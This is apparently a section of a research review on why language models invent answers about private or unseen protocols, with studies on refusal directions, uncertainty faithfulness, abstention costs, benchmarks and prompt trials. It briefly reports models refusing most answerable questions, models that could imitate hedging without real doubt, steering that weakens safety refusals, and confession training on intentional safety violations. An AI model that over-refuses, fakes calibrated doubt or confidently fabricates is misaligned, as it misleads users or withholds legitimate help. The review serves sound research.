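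A strong default also fits poorly with how often other models invent answers. Gemma 3 12B hallucinated on almost three-quarters of questions about things that do not exist, even though their names should not have activated a feature for known names. Its default may be weaker than Claude's, or something other than a familiar name may be able to override it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that familiar topics may also do so.

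Whether a model guesses also depends on the kind of fact requested. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models 15 kinds of question about made-up subjects, such as which instrument a person played. Some kinds are "linear", meaning that one simple calculation on the activation for a name gives the answer. The more linear the kind of question, the more often models invented an answer instead of declining, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. Their explanation is that the calculation produces an answer for any name, known or not. If the same holds for protocols, a model might invent Orrinfeld's port but decline to explain error 7, or the reverse.

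### One direction or several

Models also decline because a question is ambiguous or a request is harmful. If one internal direction controlled all of these refusals, training a model to refuse fewer harmless requests could also make it guess more about private protocols.

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) compares the three kinds using pairs of questions that differ as little as possible. For missing knowledge, another language model replaced a real name with a fictional one, so that "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" became "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?". One of the paper's nine categories of name is "concept or protocol", although its examples of that category are active immunity and apartheid. The researchers calculated each direction from 64 pairs and tested it on 128 others, mainly in Qwen3-4B.

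Adding the missing-knowledge direction in some middle layers made the model decline more questions about fictional things, but also more about real ones. Subtracting it reduced refusals, while random directions had no clear effect. In one example, the model was asked when a fictional baseball team, the Eco Tough-Guys, last had a no-hitter. It first replied that this was not a recognised team. After subtraction, it answered 15 June 2023, and its written reasoning placed the team in a real league.

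Itai and colleagues show the changes in refusal rates only as curves, but they give numbers for how closely the directions align. They measure this with the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

| Directions compared | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge and safety | 0.190 | 79° |
| Missing knowledge and ambiguity | 0.163 | 81° |
| Ambiguity and safety | 0.092 | 85° |

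A random direction typically has a cosine within about 0.02 of zero with any of these, so the overlap is small but real, and it can change replies. When Itai and colleagues subtracted the safety direction, the model named a made-up actress, Emily Lacey, as the performer of a fictional role it had previously said it did not recall. They warn that, conversely, trying to reduce a model's excessive caution could weaken its safety behaviour.

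*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger overlap than Itai and colleagues did, with cosines between the knowledge and safety directions of 0.699 to 0.794 across six models. The choice of questions probably explains part of the gap. Son and colleagues kept only cases where all six models declined the unanswerable and harmful requests and answered the matched controls, so their directions reflect actual refusals. Itai and colleagues selected questions by whether the thing asked about was fictional, regardless of how Qwen replied. Son and colleagues also reported the cosine at the layer where the two directions agreed most, while Itai and colleagues used the layers where steering worked best.

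Son and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the activations. Classifiers trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but those trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy. The researchers propose that a model first selects refusal and then, in later layers, selects the grounds for it. Together, the two studies suggest that refusals share a common component but also have distinct parts, though the findings differ on how large the common component is.

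Both studies used fictional or otherwise unsupported subjects to represent missing knowledge, which makes the result harder to apply to Orrinfeld. Itai and colleagues print several replies from before steering that deny the subject exists, such as one stating that the fictional country Pineworth is not a real nation. Their missing-knowledge direction may therefore combine "I don't know this" with "this does not exist". A developer who strengthened it might make the model invent fewer ports but falsely deny more often that a private protocol exists.

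### Names built from familiar words

Companies often name internal protocols with ordinary words. Unlike "Orrinfeld", a name such as "Cold Store Reporting Protocol" contains only familiar words. Such a name may set off the familiarity signal, which would weaken the model's tendency to decline and lead to more guessing. None of these experiments tested this hypothesis.

Some indirect evidence supports this. The Karpathy case shows that partial familiarity can be enough for a model to answer. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the activation at the last token of a very common name is enough to recover the whole name, as if the name were a single word in the model's vocabulary. For rarer names, that activation doesn't contain the whole name. The last word of a protocol's name is often "protocol", so the activation there might mainly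 represent sensors and protocols in general, which are familiar to the model.

Ferrando and colleagues also tested their features on 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff. Many song titles consist of ordinary words, so they are a rough stand-in for protocol names.

| Share of songs that activated | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The known-name feature | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |
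| The unknown-name feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The known-name feature was active on up to 22% of songs that the models had probably never seen, although some may share a title with an older song. But the unknown-name feature was active much more often, which counts against the hypothesis. "Turquoise Submarine" and "20 Angry Men" also count against it, because they contain only familiar words and still activated the unknown-name feature. But both resemble famous titles, and the mismatch itself may have triggered the feature. That explanation would not apply to "Cold Store Reporting Protocol", which does not resemble any famous name.

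An experiment could test this with pairs of invented names that differ in one word, such as "Cold Store Reporting Protocol" and "Orrinfeld Store Reporting Protocol". Researchers would first search a large training corpus to confirm that neither name occurs, as Jung and Gonen did for theirs. They would then ask an open model the same questions about each protocol's port, fields and error codes, and record both the replies and the familiarity features. They would need to count unflagged guesses, admissions of ignorance and denials separately. If the hypothesis is right, the names made only of familiar words should produce a stronger familiarity signal and more unflagged guesses.

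Even if both predictions held, the signal might not cause the guessing. The copying test that Che and Li used could check this. Suppose the model guesses on 70% of questions about familiar-word names and 40% of questions about unusual names, and researchers copy the signal's value from each unusual name into the run with its familiar-word partner. If guessing falls from 70% to 45%, the signal accounts for 25 of the 30 points. If it falls only to 67%, the signal accounts for 3 points, and the cause is probably something else, such as the familiar topic. Repeating the test with a few real specifications that companies wrote after the model's cutoff would show whether the result holds beyond invented names.

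The choice of model would matter, because the evidence so far comes from few models. Ferrando and colleagues, Che and Li, and Itai and colleagues all used open models with 9 billion parameters or fewer, and Claude 3.5 Haiku is two years old.

The experiment would also have to cover longer replies. Most of the questions in these studies ask for a single fact, and the map of the Batkin refusal explains only the first word of the apology. A model may begin a setup guide by saying it is unsure and still list five invented fields. A mechanism that controls the opening words cannot explain those fields, so researchers would need to record the signals again just before the model writes each one.

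## Measuring whether a model's stated doubt matches its answers

Studying a model's activations requires access to its parameters, which the makers of the best-known chat assistants do not release. An outsider can still estimate how unsure a model is by asking it the same question many times. Chat models usually choose each token partly at random, so their replies can vary. If a technician asks for Orrinfeld's port in ten new conversations and gets four different numbers, the model is unsure of the port, even if each reply sounds certain.

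Researchers call this variation intrinsic uncertainty. They compare it with stated uncertainty, which is how unsure the wording sounds. If the two match for each answer, the model expresses its uncertainty faithfully.

### Scoring confidence and wording

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, turned this comparison into a score. They took one answer from a model, asked the same question 20 more times, and had another language model check whether each new answer contradicted the first. "August 1961" does not contradict "1961", but "1962" does. The model's confidence in a claim is then

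confidence = 1 − (number of contradicting answers ÷ number of further answers)

To score the wording, they used decisiveness, the probability that a reader would give to the claim if they had only the reply to go on. A flat statement scores close to 1, and "I think it was 1961, but I'm not sure" scores much lower. A language model assigned these scores too, and they generally agreed with a survey of how people interpret phrases such as "highly likely". The faithfulness of a reply is

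faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence| over all its claims

A reply loses points for stating a shaky claim flatly and also for hedging a claim the model would repeat every time.

A simple average of these scores over many questions can overrate a model that never hedges. Such a model's average faithfulness equals its average confidence, so it scores well whenever the questions are easy. Yona, Aharoni and Geva therefore sort the answers into ten bands of confidence from 0 to 1 and give each band equal weight. They call the result conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). A model that never hedges gets 0.5, because its faithfulness equals its confidence, which averages 0.5 across the bands.

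cMFG scores are compared with a baseline of 0.5, but some equally uninformative habits score higher. A model that describes every claim as having an even chance of being right always has a decisiveness of 0.5. This differs from its confidence by 0.25 on average, so its cMFG is 0.75. A score of 0.7 therefore doesn't by itself show that a model hedges where it is less confident.

### A guess that never varies

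Suppose Orrinfeld's technician asks how a sensor logs in and which port it uses. The model replies, "The sensor sends its key in an Authorization header to port 8883." A header is a labelled line at the start of a message, and Authorization is the usual label for login details on the web. The technician asks the same question ten more times. The table shows invented results alongside the correct details from the specification.

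| Detail in the first reply | Ten further answers | Confidence | Faithfulness if stated flatly | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization header | All ten agree | 1.0 | 1.0 | X-Sensor-Key header |
| Port 8883 | Four agree; three give 443, two 8080, one 1883 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Port 8883 |

The first reply has a faithfulness of 0.7, the average of the scores for its two details. The model could raise this to 1.0 by hedging only the port: "The sensor sends its key in an Authorization header. The port might be 8883, but I'm not sure." This reply matches the model's intrinsic uncertainty, but it hedges the port, which is correct, while stating the incorrect header as fact.

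The port and the header name are both guesses, since the model has never seen the specification. They differ only in how strong the convention is. Many ports are plausible for a sensor, but one header name dominates public text, so the model gives that name every time. Repeated sampling shows how much the model's answers vary, but not whether the model has a source. The method works best where a protocol's designers had many reasonable options, and it can miss a guess completely where almost all other protocols make the same choice.

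Researchers have documented such errors about public facts. The survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues cites evidence of high-certainty hallucinations across models and tasks. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias call confident errors "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can fix them. For a private protocol, that knowledge has to come from the document.

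A technician can check whether the model is guessing about Orrinfeld by asking it the same question about three made-up protocols. If the model gives an Authorization header for those too, its original answer probably comes from convention rather than from anything it learned about Orrinfeld. That answer could still be correct, but the technician would know to look it up.

The sampling method's confidence of 0.4 is also a rough figure because it rests on only ten further answers. If the model's long-run rate for 8883 is 40%, about two-thirds of such samples will contain between three and five matching answers. Another weakness is that the formula counts only contradictions. If seven of the ten answers had been "I don't know the port" and the other three had been 8883, the formula, read literally, would give port 8883 a confidence of 1.0. Anyone who uses this method on unseen protocols should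 count refusals separately.

### Results since 2024

Yona, Aharoni and Geva tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Gemini on two sets of factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, none of the models hedged, and their cMFG scores were between 0.52 and 0.57. When the prompt told the models to express uncertainty, the best combination of model and prompt scored 0.70. Even then, the hedges correlated only weakly with the models' confidence.

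Later work has tried to train models to express doubt that matches their answers. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, fine-tuned models on samples of the models' own answers with hedges added. Yona, Geva and Matias point out that the right hedge depends on what the model currently knows, which is a problem for any fixed set of examples. If the model has since learned a fact, training it on an example that hedges that fact with "I'm not sure" teaches it to express doubt it no longer has.

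*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) partly avoids this by sampling from the model during training. The model gives each sentence of an answer a confidence score, and earns more reward the closer that score is to how consistently it repeats the sentence across samples. It also predicts how well its scores will match that consistency. Among the better answers, training gives extra weight to those with accurate predictions. Afterwards, a separate model turns the scores into ordinary hedges.

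The table shows average results over ten datasets, measured with a revised version of cMFG that covers only the range of confidence a model shows. The three commercial models used a prompt that *MetaFaith* (2025) introduced to make wording more faithful.

| Model | Without the new training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With self-prediction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
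| Qwen3 8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.70 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.66 | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | – | – |

The gains are large, especially since the training used only 2,000 questions from a single dataset. The commercial models, which their makers have since replaced, all scored below 0.75, which is what a model whose confidence spanned the full range would score by calling everything an even chance. But the training targets consistency, so it would probably teach a model to hedge about Orrinfeld's port and to state the wrong header with full confidence. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues caution that better faithfulness is no substitute for verification.

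These scores depend on how people read hedges. A model might use "probably" differently from people but still use it consistently, so a regular user could learn what it meant. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets. For each hedge, they calculated the model's average confidence in the sentences that contained it, then checked how well that average predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 on the same kind of task and 0.26 on a different kind. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rose less, from 0.08 to 0.12.

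Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order across tasks, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. For Qwen3 32B, the rank correlation across tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences. So a technician who has learned from questions about MQTT how often a chatbot is right when it says "probably" can't rely on that when asking about Orrinfeld.

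Reasoning models complicate measurement further because they express doubt throughout their working. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared two ordinary models with versions trained on long chains of reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, the decisiveness of the Llama model's wording fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after this training, while its confidence, estimated from its internal activations, rose slightly from 0.84 to 0.89. A phrase such as "wait, is it 8883?" in a model's working may therefore be a habit of style, so it is weaker evidence of real doubt than it appears.

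Gani and colleagues also estimated confidence for the same text in three ways: from activations, from the probabilities of individual tokens, and by resampling each step of the working. Averaged over whole chains of reasoning, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the token-probability estimate but only 0.10 with the resampling estimate. Whether a model's wording appears to match its confidence therefore depends on how confidence is estimated.

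### The cost of abstaining

Yona, Geva and Matias argue that getting models to abstain whenever they would be wrong is too hard to be the only goal, which makes faithful wording worth pursuing even if it seems more modest. They start from the claim that recent models make fewer factual errors mainly because they have learned more facts, not because they are better at recognising what they don't know.

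Calibration and discrimination are separate measures of a model's stated confidence. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy on average, so that 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence are right. A model that gives every answer 60% confidence and gets 60% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help in deciding which answers to withhold. That decision requires discrimination, meaning higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones.

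The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a model gives two right answers with confidence 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones with 0.7 and 0.3. The right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

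In the studies that Yona, Geva and Matias reviewed, scores for realistic factual questions mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85. One study found an average of 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. Another put GPT-4 at no more than 0.79 on medical questions, and a third put GPT-4o-mini at 0.68 to 0.72 on facts in biographies. These models are older. The researchers present the limit as a conjecture.

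To show what such scores imply, they simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, with near-perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.71. They then withheld the least confident answers until only 5% of all questions received a wrong answer. This also discarded 52% of the right answers. The table shows the effect per 1,000 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 750 | 250 | 0 |
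| Withhold low-confidence answers | 360 | 50 | 590 |

Even after these right answers are discarded, about 12% of the answers given are wrong (50 of 410). At an AUROC of 0.85, meeting the same target would discard about 28% of the right answers. That share falls below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or above, well above the reported results for any current method on questions that depend on knowledge.

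Yona, Geva and Matias also cite OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar et al., 2025) as evidence that models cannot detect many of their own errors. By their account, the training got models to confess to intentional safety violations, but this did not carry over to hallucinations. They infer that training can't make a model report errors it does not represent internally. They give no figures for the failure, so their account doesn't show whether it was partial or complete. Another possible explanation is that models do carry signals that a name is unfamiliar, but confession training may not have connected those signals to the confession.

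From these premises, they conclude that developers who treat every error as a hallucination must either accept some errors or lose correct answers. They propose counting only confident errors as hallucinations and having models express doubt when they are unsure. If a calibrated model has 60% confidence in each of a group of answers, withholding the group loses the 60% that are right. Giving the answers with a suitable hedge keeps those and warns the reader about the other 40%. They argue that this is feasible because the model only has to know how likely it would be to give a conflicting answer, not whether its answer is true.

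The argument is convincing for public facts, where a model knows some answers and partly knows others. The 52% figure doesn't apply to private protocols, because the model doesn't know the specification. If it abstained on every question about Orrinfeld, the technician would lose only guesses, some of which would have been right because the protocol follows convention in places. Those guesses can still be useful if the model flags them as guesses, so the proposed remedy suits the technician too.

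### Objections to expressing doubt

Yona, Geva and Matias respond to the objection that their proposal could draw effort away from making models more knowledgeable. They reply that the two goals are complementary and that developers already have strong reasons to improve models' knowledge. The objection is weak for private protocols, because a developer can't train a model on a specification that a company keeps to itself.

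Another objection is that users prefer decisive answers and may see constant hedging as incompetence. The reply is that the proposal covers factual questions, not creative work, and that a model can attach its doubt to a single date or line of code. In a setup guide for Orrinfeld's sensors, this could mean one comment beside the port number. This argument does not establish how readers respond to such comments.

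The third, more technical objection is that models may contain a reliable internal signal of truth, in which case researchers should look for better ways to read it instead of settling for hedges. Yona, Geva and Matias support that search, but they doubt that one signal covers every obscure fact and point out that usable signals of confidence already exist. As part of their case, they cite two studies in which reasoning models expressed their confidence better than other models. The results of Gani and colleagues point the other way, which weakens this part of the reply. For an unseen protocol, the objection fails because the true port was never in the training data, so no method can read it out of the model.

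They also warn that a model could learn to imitate faithful doubt without matching its hedges to its actual uncertainty, for example by hedging whenever a question contains a rare name. That would be a fault in a system meant to report its own confidence, but it could help Orrinfeld's technician, because the rare name would prompt the model to hedge on the header as well as the port, even though its answer about the header never varies.

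### Frontier models on tests that penalise errors

Developers and buyers more often compare models on how many questions they get right, get wrong or decline. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, and attempted accuracy is the share of attempted questions answered correctly. SimpleQA's F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either one is low. In OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison, o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-thinking-mini, but its attempted accuracy works out lower (24% versus 46%), as does its F1 score (0.24 versus 0.30).

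Yona, Geva and Matias plotted results from *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas and colleagues, 2025), another test of short factual questions. Most of the leading models rarely declined to answer and made many errors. Those with few errors declined many questions and had lower accuracy. None came close to combining high accuracy with few errors.

More recent results are available for AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models get no search tools or documents. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A grading model then marks each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The two main scores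 are

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (partly correct + incorrect + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. A model with 90 correct answers, 8 wrong ones and 2 refusals out of 100 has a hallucination rate of 80%, although only 8% of its replies are wrong.

The table compares two models from the launch in November 2025 with two from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the test's October 2026 revision. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

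| Model | Test | Correct (%) | Incorrect (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | Original | 39 | about 49 | 81 | about −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original | 36 | about 31 | about 49 | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68 | about 22 | about 69 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | about 59 | about 5 | 11 | 54 |

At launch, the highest net score among 36 models was 4.8, and a program that declined every question would have come fourth. Scores have risen a great deal since then, and Artificial Analysis recorded 44 for GPT-6 Astra before the revision. The revision removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the two halves of the table aren't directly comparable.

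Claude Fable 5.1 fits the claim that models have improved mainly by learning more. Before the revision, it answered 67% of questions correctly and had a net score of 43, which implies a hallucination rate of about 73%, well above that of Claude 4.1 Opus. It knew far more than the older model but guessed more often when it didn't know. The questions it missed may have been harder, which would make the comparison less exact.

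Gemini 4 Carbon is better evidence that models can also improve at declining. Of its replies that were clearly right or wrong, about 93% were right, and it answered well over half of all the questions correctly. This is closer to the combination that Yona, Geva and Matias found missing. It doesn't refute their conjecture, because the published scores don't show how many right answers Carbon withheld. Someone would have to make it answer every question, then measure how many right answers it loses as it becomes more cautious.

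Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, had the lowest hallucination rate on the revised test, at 4%. Its net score was not among the top three, so it answered no more than about 49% of the questions correctly, fewer than Carbon did. An even lower rate can mean very little. Before the revision, a small model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, presumably because it declined nearly everything.

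These scores may not reliably predict how the same models would handle Orrinfeld. The questions come from published sources, and the prompt includes an invitation to abstain, which a technician's question normally lacks. The marking also gives no credit for flagging a guess. A reply counts as "not attempted" only if it contains no answer, so "Port 8883, but that is a guess" would lose a point if the port were wrong, just as "Port 8883" would.

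## Trials of prompts meant to reduce guessing

A technician can't retrain a chatbot or change how developers score it, but can change the prompt. Five changes seem most likely to reduce guessing: giving the model permission to say "I don't know", telling it not to answer below a set level of confidence, asking what it knows before asking for details, requiring a label on each claim, and telling it that the protocol is private. Trials are most directly relevant to the first two. The case for the other three depends more on reasoning, although direct trials of them may exist.

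### A one-line caution in medical questions

In August 2025 the journal Communications Medicine published a trial by Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, they wrote fictional patient scenarios, each containing one made-up disease, symptom or test. They gave the models each scenario twice, once unchanged and once with a one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives the number of scenarios as 300. The made-up terms included a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign".

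Without the caution in the prompt, six chatbots hallucinated about the invented detail in 50% to 82% of cases. They often went beyond repeating it and explained conditions that do not exist. Eyal Klang, one of the senior authors, said the caution cut these errors "nearly in half". Medical Economics (2025) reports that GPT-4o's rate fell from 53% to 23% with the caution.

The group then repeated the test on a newer model, GPT-5, giving it otherwise standard cases with one fabricated detail inserted (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025, *New Model, Old Risks?*, preprint).

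| Model | Errors without the caution | Errors with it | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% | about 57% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 7.67% | about 88% |

Without a warning, GPT-5 went along with the invention more often than GPT-4o, but with a warning it did so much less often. So a model's response to a plain question may not predict its response to one that includes a warning. The two models were tested on separate occasions, and OpenAI has since replaced both, so the exact gap between them matters less than the size of the drop after a warning.

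It is hard to tell which part of the caution worked, because the trial tested all the parts together. Besides warning the models about the input, the caution told them to use only validated information and to acknowledge uncertainty, according to HealthDay.

The larger gap is that the trial did not measure how many correct answers models lose by being more cautious. Every scenario contained an invented term, so a model that rejected every unfamiliar term would have had a perfect score. To measure the loss, researchers would need to replace the invented serum neurostatin with a rare but real blood test in matching scenarios, and count how often the model wrongly doubted it.

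The caution also warns of mistakes in the question, which helps Orrinfeld's technician only some of the time. If the technician misreads the log and asks about error 77, when the codes stop at 9, the warning could stop the model from explaining a code that does not exist. But the technician also typed the protocol's name, and a model that has learned to treat unfamiliar names as suspect may reply that there is no Orrinfeld Sensor Protocol. For a private protocol, the user wants the model to accept the name and treat its own answer as uncertain.

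### Permission to say "I don't know"

Omar's trial of a cautionary prompt comes closest to testing permission, because the prompt invited the models to admit uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues tested a prompt that encouraged answering instead, and found that GPT-5-mini answered almost every question when told that only fully correct answers would earn credit. If one sentence can have that much effect, a sentence encouraging caution could plausibly reduce guessing somewhat.

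Models given the same explicit permission to refuse can behave very differently. Muhamed and colleagues offered all their models a set of refusal codes. GPT-4o refused most of the questions it should have answered, while o4-mini answered about a fifth of those it should have refused. The experiment had no version without the codes, so it is unclear how much of GPT-4o's caution came from the prompt.

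Some prompts ask the model to express doubt in its wording instead of refusing, which should lose fewer answers. Such prompts raised faithfulness scores somewhat in tests by Yona, Aharoni and Geva. *MetaFaith* (2025) developed the idea into what Yona, Geva and Matias call metacognitive prompting, which draws on a model's awareness of its own uncertainty and which they list as a promising direction. A later study compared commercial models using the *MetaFaith* prompt with specially trained models, so it doesn't isolate the prompt's effect.

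Even perfectly faithful wording would not flag a convention that the model repeats every time, such as its guess at Orrinfeld's login header.

### Stated thresholds

A threshold prompt, such as "Answer only if you are at least 75% confident," sets a minimum confidence for answering. Kalai and colleagues proposed scoring rules that would reward models for following such a threshold, but the leading models they tested still answered too often when the prompt stated the rule.

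The confidence figures that models give help to explain this. Muhamed and colleagues changed their prompts to ask for a level of confidence with each reply, then calculated the expected calibration error. To get this figure, researchers sort replies into bands by stated confidence and compare each band's average confidence with its accuracy:

expected calibration error = Σ (replies in the band ÷ all replies) × |accuracy − confidence|

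A score of 0 means that stated confidence matches accuracy in every band. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best overall score, 0.286, so its stated confidence was off by nearly 29 percentage points on average. More than 73% of predictions came with maximum confidence, although accuracy was between 40% and 69%.

If a model reports maximum confidence for 73 of 100 replies, thresholds of 75% and 95% both let all 73 through. These questions came with documents, and stated confidence might vary more when a model answers from memory. Even so, a technician has little reason to think the model interprets "75%" as they do.

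The models were better calibrated when they refused than when they answered, though they were poorly calibrated in both cases. Their calibration error ranged from 0.226 to 0.519 for refusals and from 0.406 to 0.580 for answers. A high-confidence refusal is therefore somewhat more trustworthy than a high-confidence answer.

### Why willingness is easier to change than knowledge

An instruction can change a model's replies without changing what it has learned. The scoring rule in GPT-5-mini's prompt changed only the model's threshold for answering, not its parameters.

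The invented example below shows the effect of moving that point. It generously assumes that the model follows a threshold exactly and that it measures its confidence by how consistently it would give the same answer.

| Question | Confidence | Is the answer right? | Threshold of 50% | Threshold of 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQTT's port for encrypted traffic | 1.0 | Yes | Answers | Answers |
| MQTT 5's code for "not authorized" | 0.6 | Yes | Answers | Declines |
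| Orrinfeld's login header | 1.0 | No | Answers | Answers |
| Orrinfeld's port | 0.4 | Yes, by luck | Declines | Declines |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 75% removes a correct answer about MQTT but no errors. The wrong answer about the login header remains at any threshold, because the model gives it as consistently as it gives MQTT's port. To separate the two answers, the model would need information showing that one came from documentation and the other from the conventions of other protocols. Asking it to be more careful doesn't provide that information. The simulation by Yona, Geva and Matias showed a similar loss of correct answers about public facts.

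Instructions can still help, because a model sometimes detects a problem and answers anyway. Dasu and colleagues argue that this happens in many of the failures in their benchmark, where the model writes that a package may not exist and then writes the code. Hedged replies made up only 4% of the ungrounded replies from the two oldest models, but 29% of those from the three models that hallucinated least. Dasu and colleagues interpret this as two stages of learning, in which a model learns to detect a suspect request before it learns to act on what it has detected. The trend across all 17 models falls just short of statistical significance, so their interpretation is reasonable but not established.

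GPT-5's response to the medical caution may be another example. The caution did not list real blood tests, yet the model stopped accepting most of the false ones. Either the model could already recognize serum neurostatin as unfamiliar and the caution led it to use that information, or the caution led it to question all tests, including real ones. The trial lacked the controls needed to determine which explanation is correct.

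### Asking what the model knows first

The experiments with made-up terms showed that models accept an invented name more readily when a question takes it for granted. This suggests that users could first ask whether the thing exists, or what the model knows about it, and request details only after reading the reply. Dasu and colleagues recommend something similar for coding tools, which could check with the model whether a request is feasible before requesting the program, but they did not test it. The evidence comes from comparing questions that were each put to a model separately, and the two-step procedure may not have been tested at all.

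A prompt meant to reduce guessing could fail in a conversation in ways that separate questions can't reveal, because the model's first reply becomes part of the context for its second. If the first reply was "I have no information about this protocol", a later guess may be less likely. But if the user asks for the port anyway, the model may take the request as a sign that the user wants a guess. If the first reply was "Yes, this is a protocol for warehouse sensors", the model may build on that claim as if it were settled.

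Dasu and colleagues' figures give a rough estimate of what a tool could gain by stopping whenever a model's reply expresses doubt. For the three models that hallucinated least, blocking every hedged reply would have reduced ungrounded code from about 26% of replies to about 19%. The reduction might be larger if the tool asked directly whether a request was feasible, because replies might then include doubts that models would otherwise omit. It is unknown how often that question would also lead models to report problems that don't exist. The models almost never refused solvable requests, but nobody had asked them to consider feasibility first.

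For a private protocol, "What information do you have about this protocol, and where does it come from?" is a better opening question than "Does the Orrinfeld Sensor Protocol exist?" The technician already knows that the protocol exists, but the model doesn't, so it could only answer the existence question with a false "no" or a guessed "yes". The reply to the better question is still weak evidence, since a model may claim to know a name that it doesn't.

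A similar but simpler change is to phrase the request as a question. Requests phrased as routine work led to more fabrication than requests phrased as questions, though the comparison was not a controlled trial. Dasu and colleagues warn that software that turns issue-tracker tickets into prompts may face a higher risk for this reason. A user could easily try "Do you know how a sensor logs in?" in place of "Write the login section of our setup guide."

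### Labelling each claim

A user can ask the model to mark every detail as taken from the supplied text, based on general convention, or guessed. Unlike a threshold, this instruction concerns where a detail comes from rather than how sure the model is, which makes it a better fit for the login header. The model would repeat "Authorization" every time, so an accurate report of its confidence would be high, but the correct label would still be "convention".

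Readers should also lose fewer answers when the model labels its guesses than when it abstains, because it can still give the guess along with the label. But labels make responses longer and somewhat more tiring to read.

The refusal codes in the experiment by Muhamed and colleagues loosely resemble such labels, since each code gave a reason. Models were better at detecting that something was wrong than at identifying what. GPT-4o was among the best at detecting flawed questions, but chose the right category only 54.1% of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet refused with the correct reason in 73.0% of the cases that called for refusal when it had a single document, and in 36.1% when it had several. The highest score with several documents was DeepSeek-R1's, at only 47.4%. If labels for individual claims behave similarly, a model might often detect that a detail needs a warning but attach the wrong one,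 and do so more often as the user pastes in more text.

A model can also invent a source. MiniMax-M3 fabricated less than any other model Dasu and colleagues tested, yet it described @secure-io/sanitize, a package that does not exist, as a Microsoft library. They observe that a reader who sees a well-known company's name has less reason to check whether the package exists. A false "from your text" label could reassure Orrinfeld's technician in the same way.

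The prompt can guard against mislabelled guesses by asking for evidence the technician can check. If the model labels a detail as coming from the specification, it should quote the exact words so that the technician can search for them. If it labels a detail as convention, it should name a public protocol that follows it. Labelling a guess as text from the specification does a lot of harm, but confusing a guess with convention does little, because the technician has to look up the detail in either case.

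### Telling the model that the protocol is private

A model cannot tell from an unfamiliar name whether a protocol is private, recent, rare or made up. The technician can settle this by writing, "Our company wrote this protocol and has never published it, so assume you have not seen the specification." Unlike permission and thresholds, which are meant to help the model make better use of what it already has, this sentence gives it new information.

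In the table of four questions, the sentence would apply to both Orrinfeld rows and to neither of the MQTT rows. It gives the model a reason to mark the login header as unconfirmed even though its answer is consistent, and still lets it answer about MQTT. It should also keep the model from denying that the protocol exists, since the user has said that it does. These effects are inferred from how the errors arise. The experiments with private and unfamiliar software did not compare prompts with and without such a sentence, and *RFCLLM* told its models the opposite, that they were experts who knew the protocol very well.

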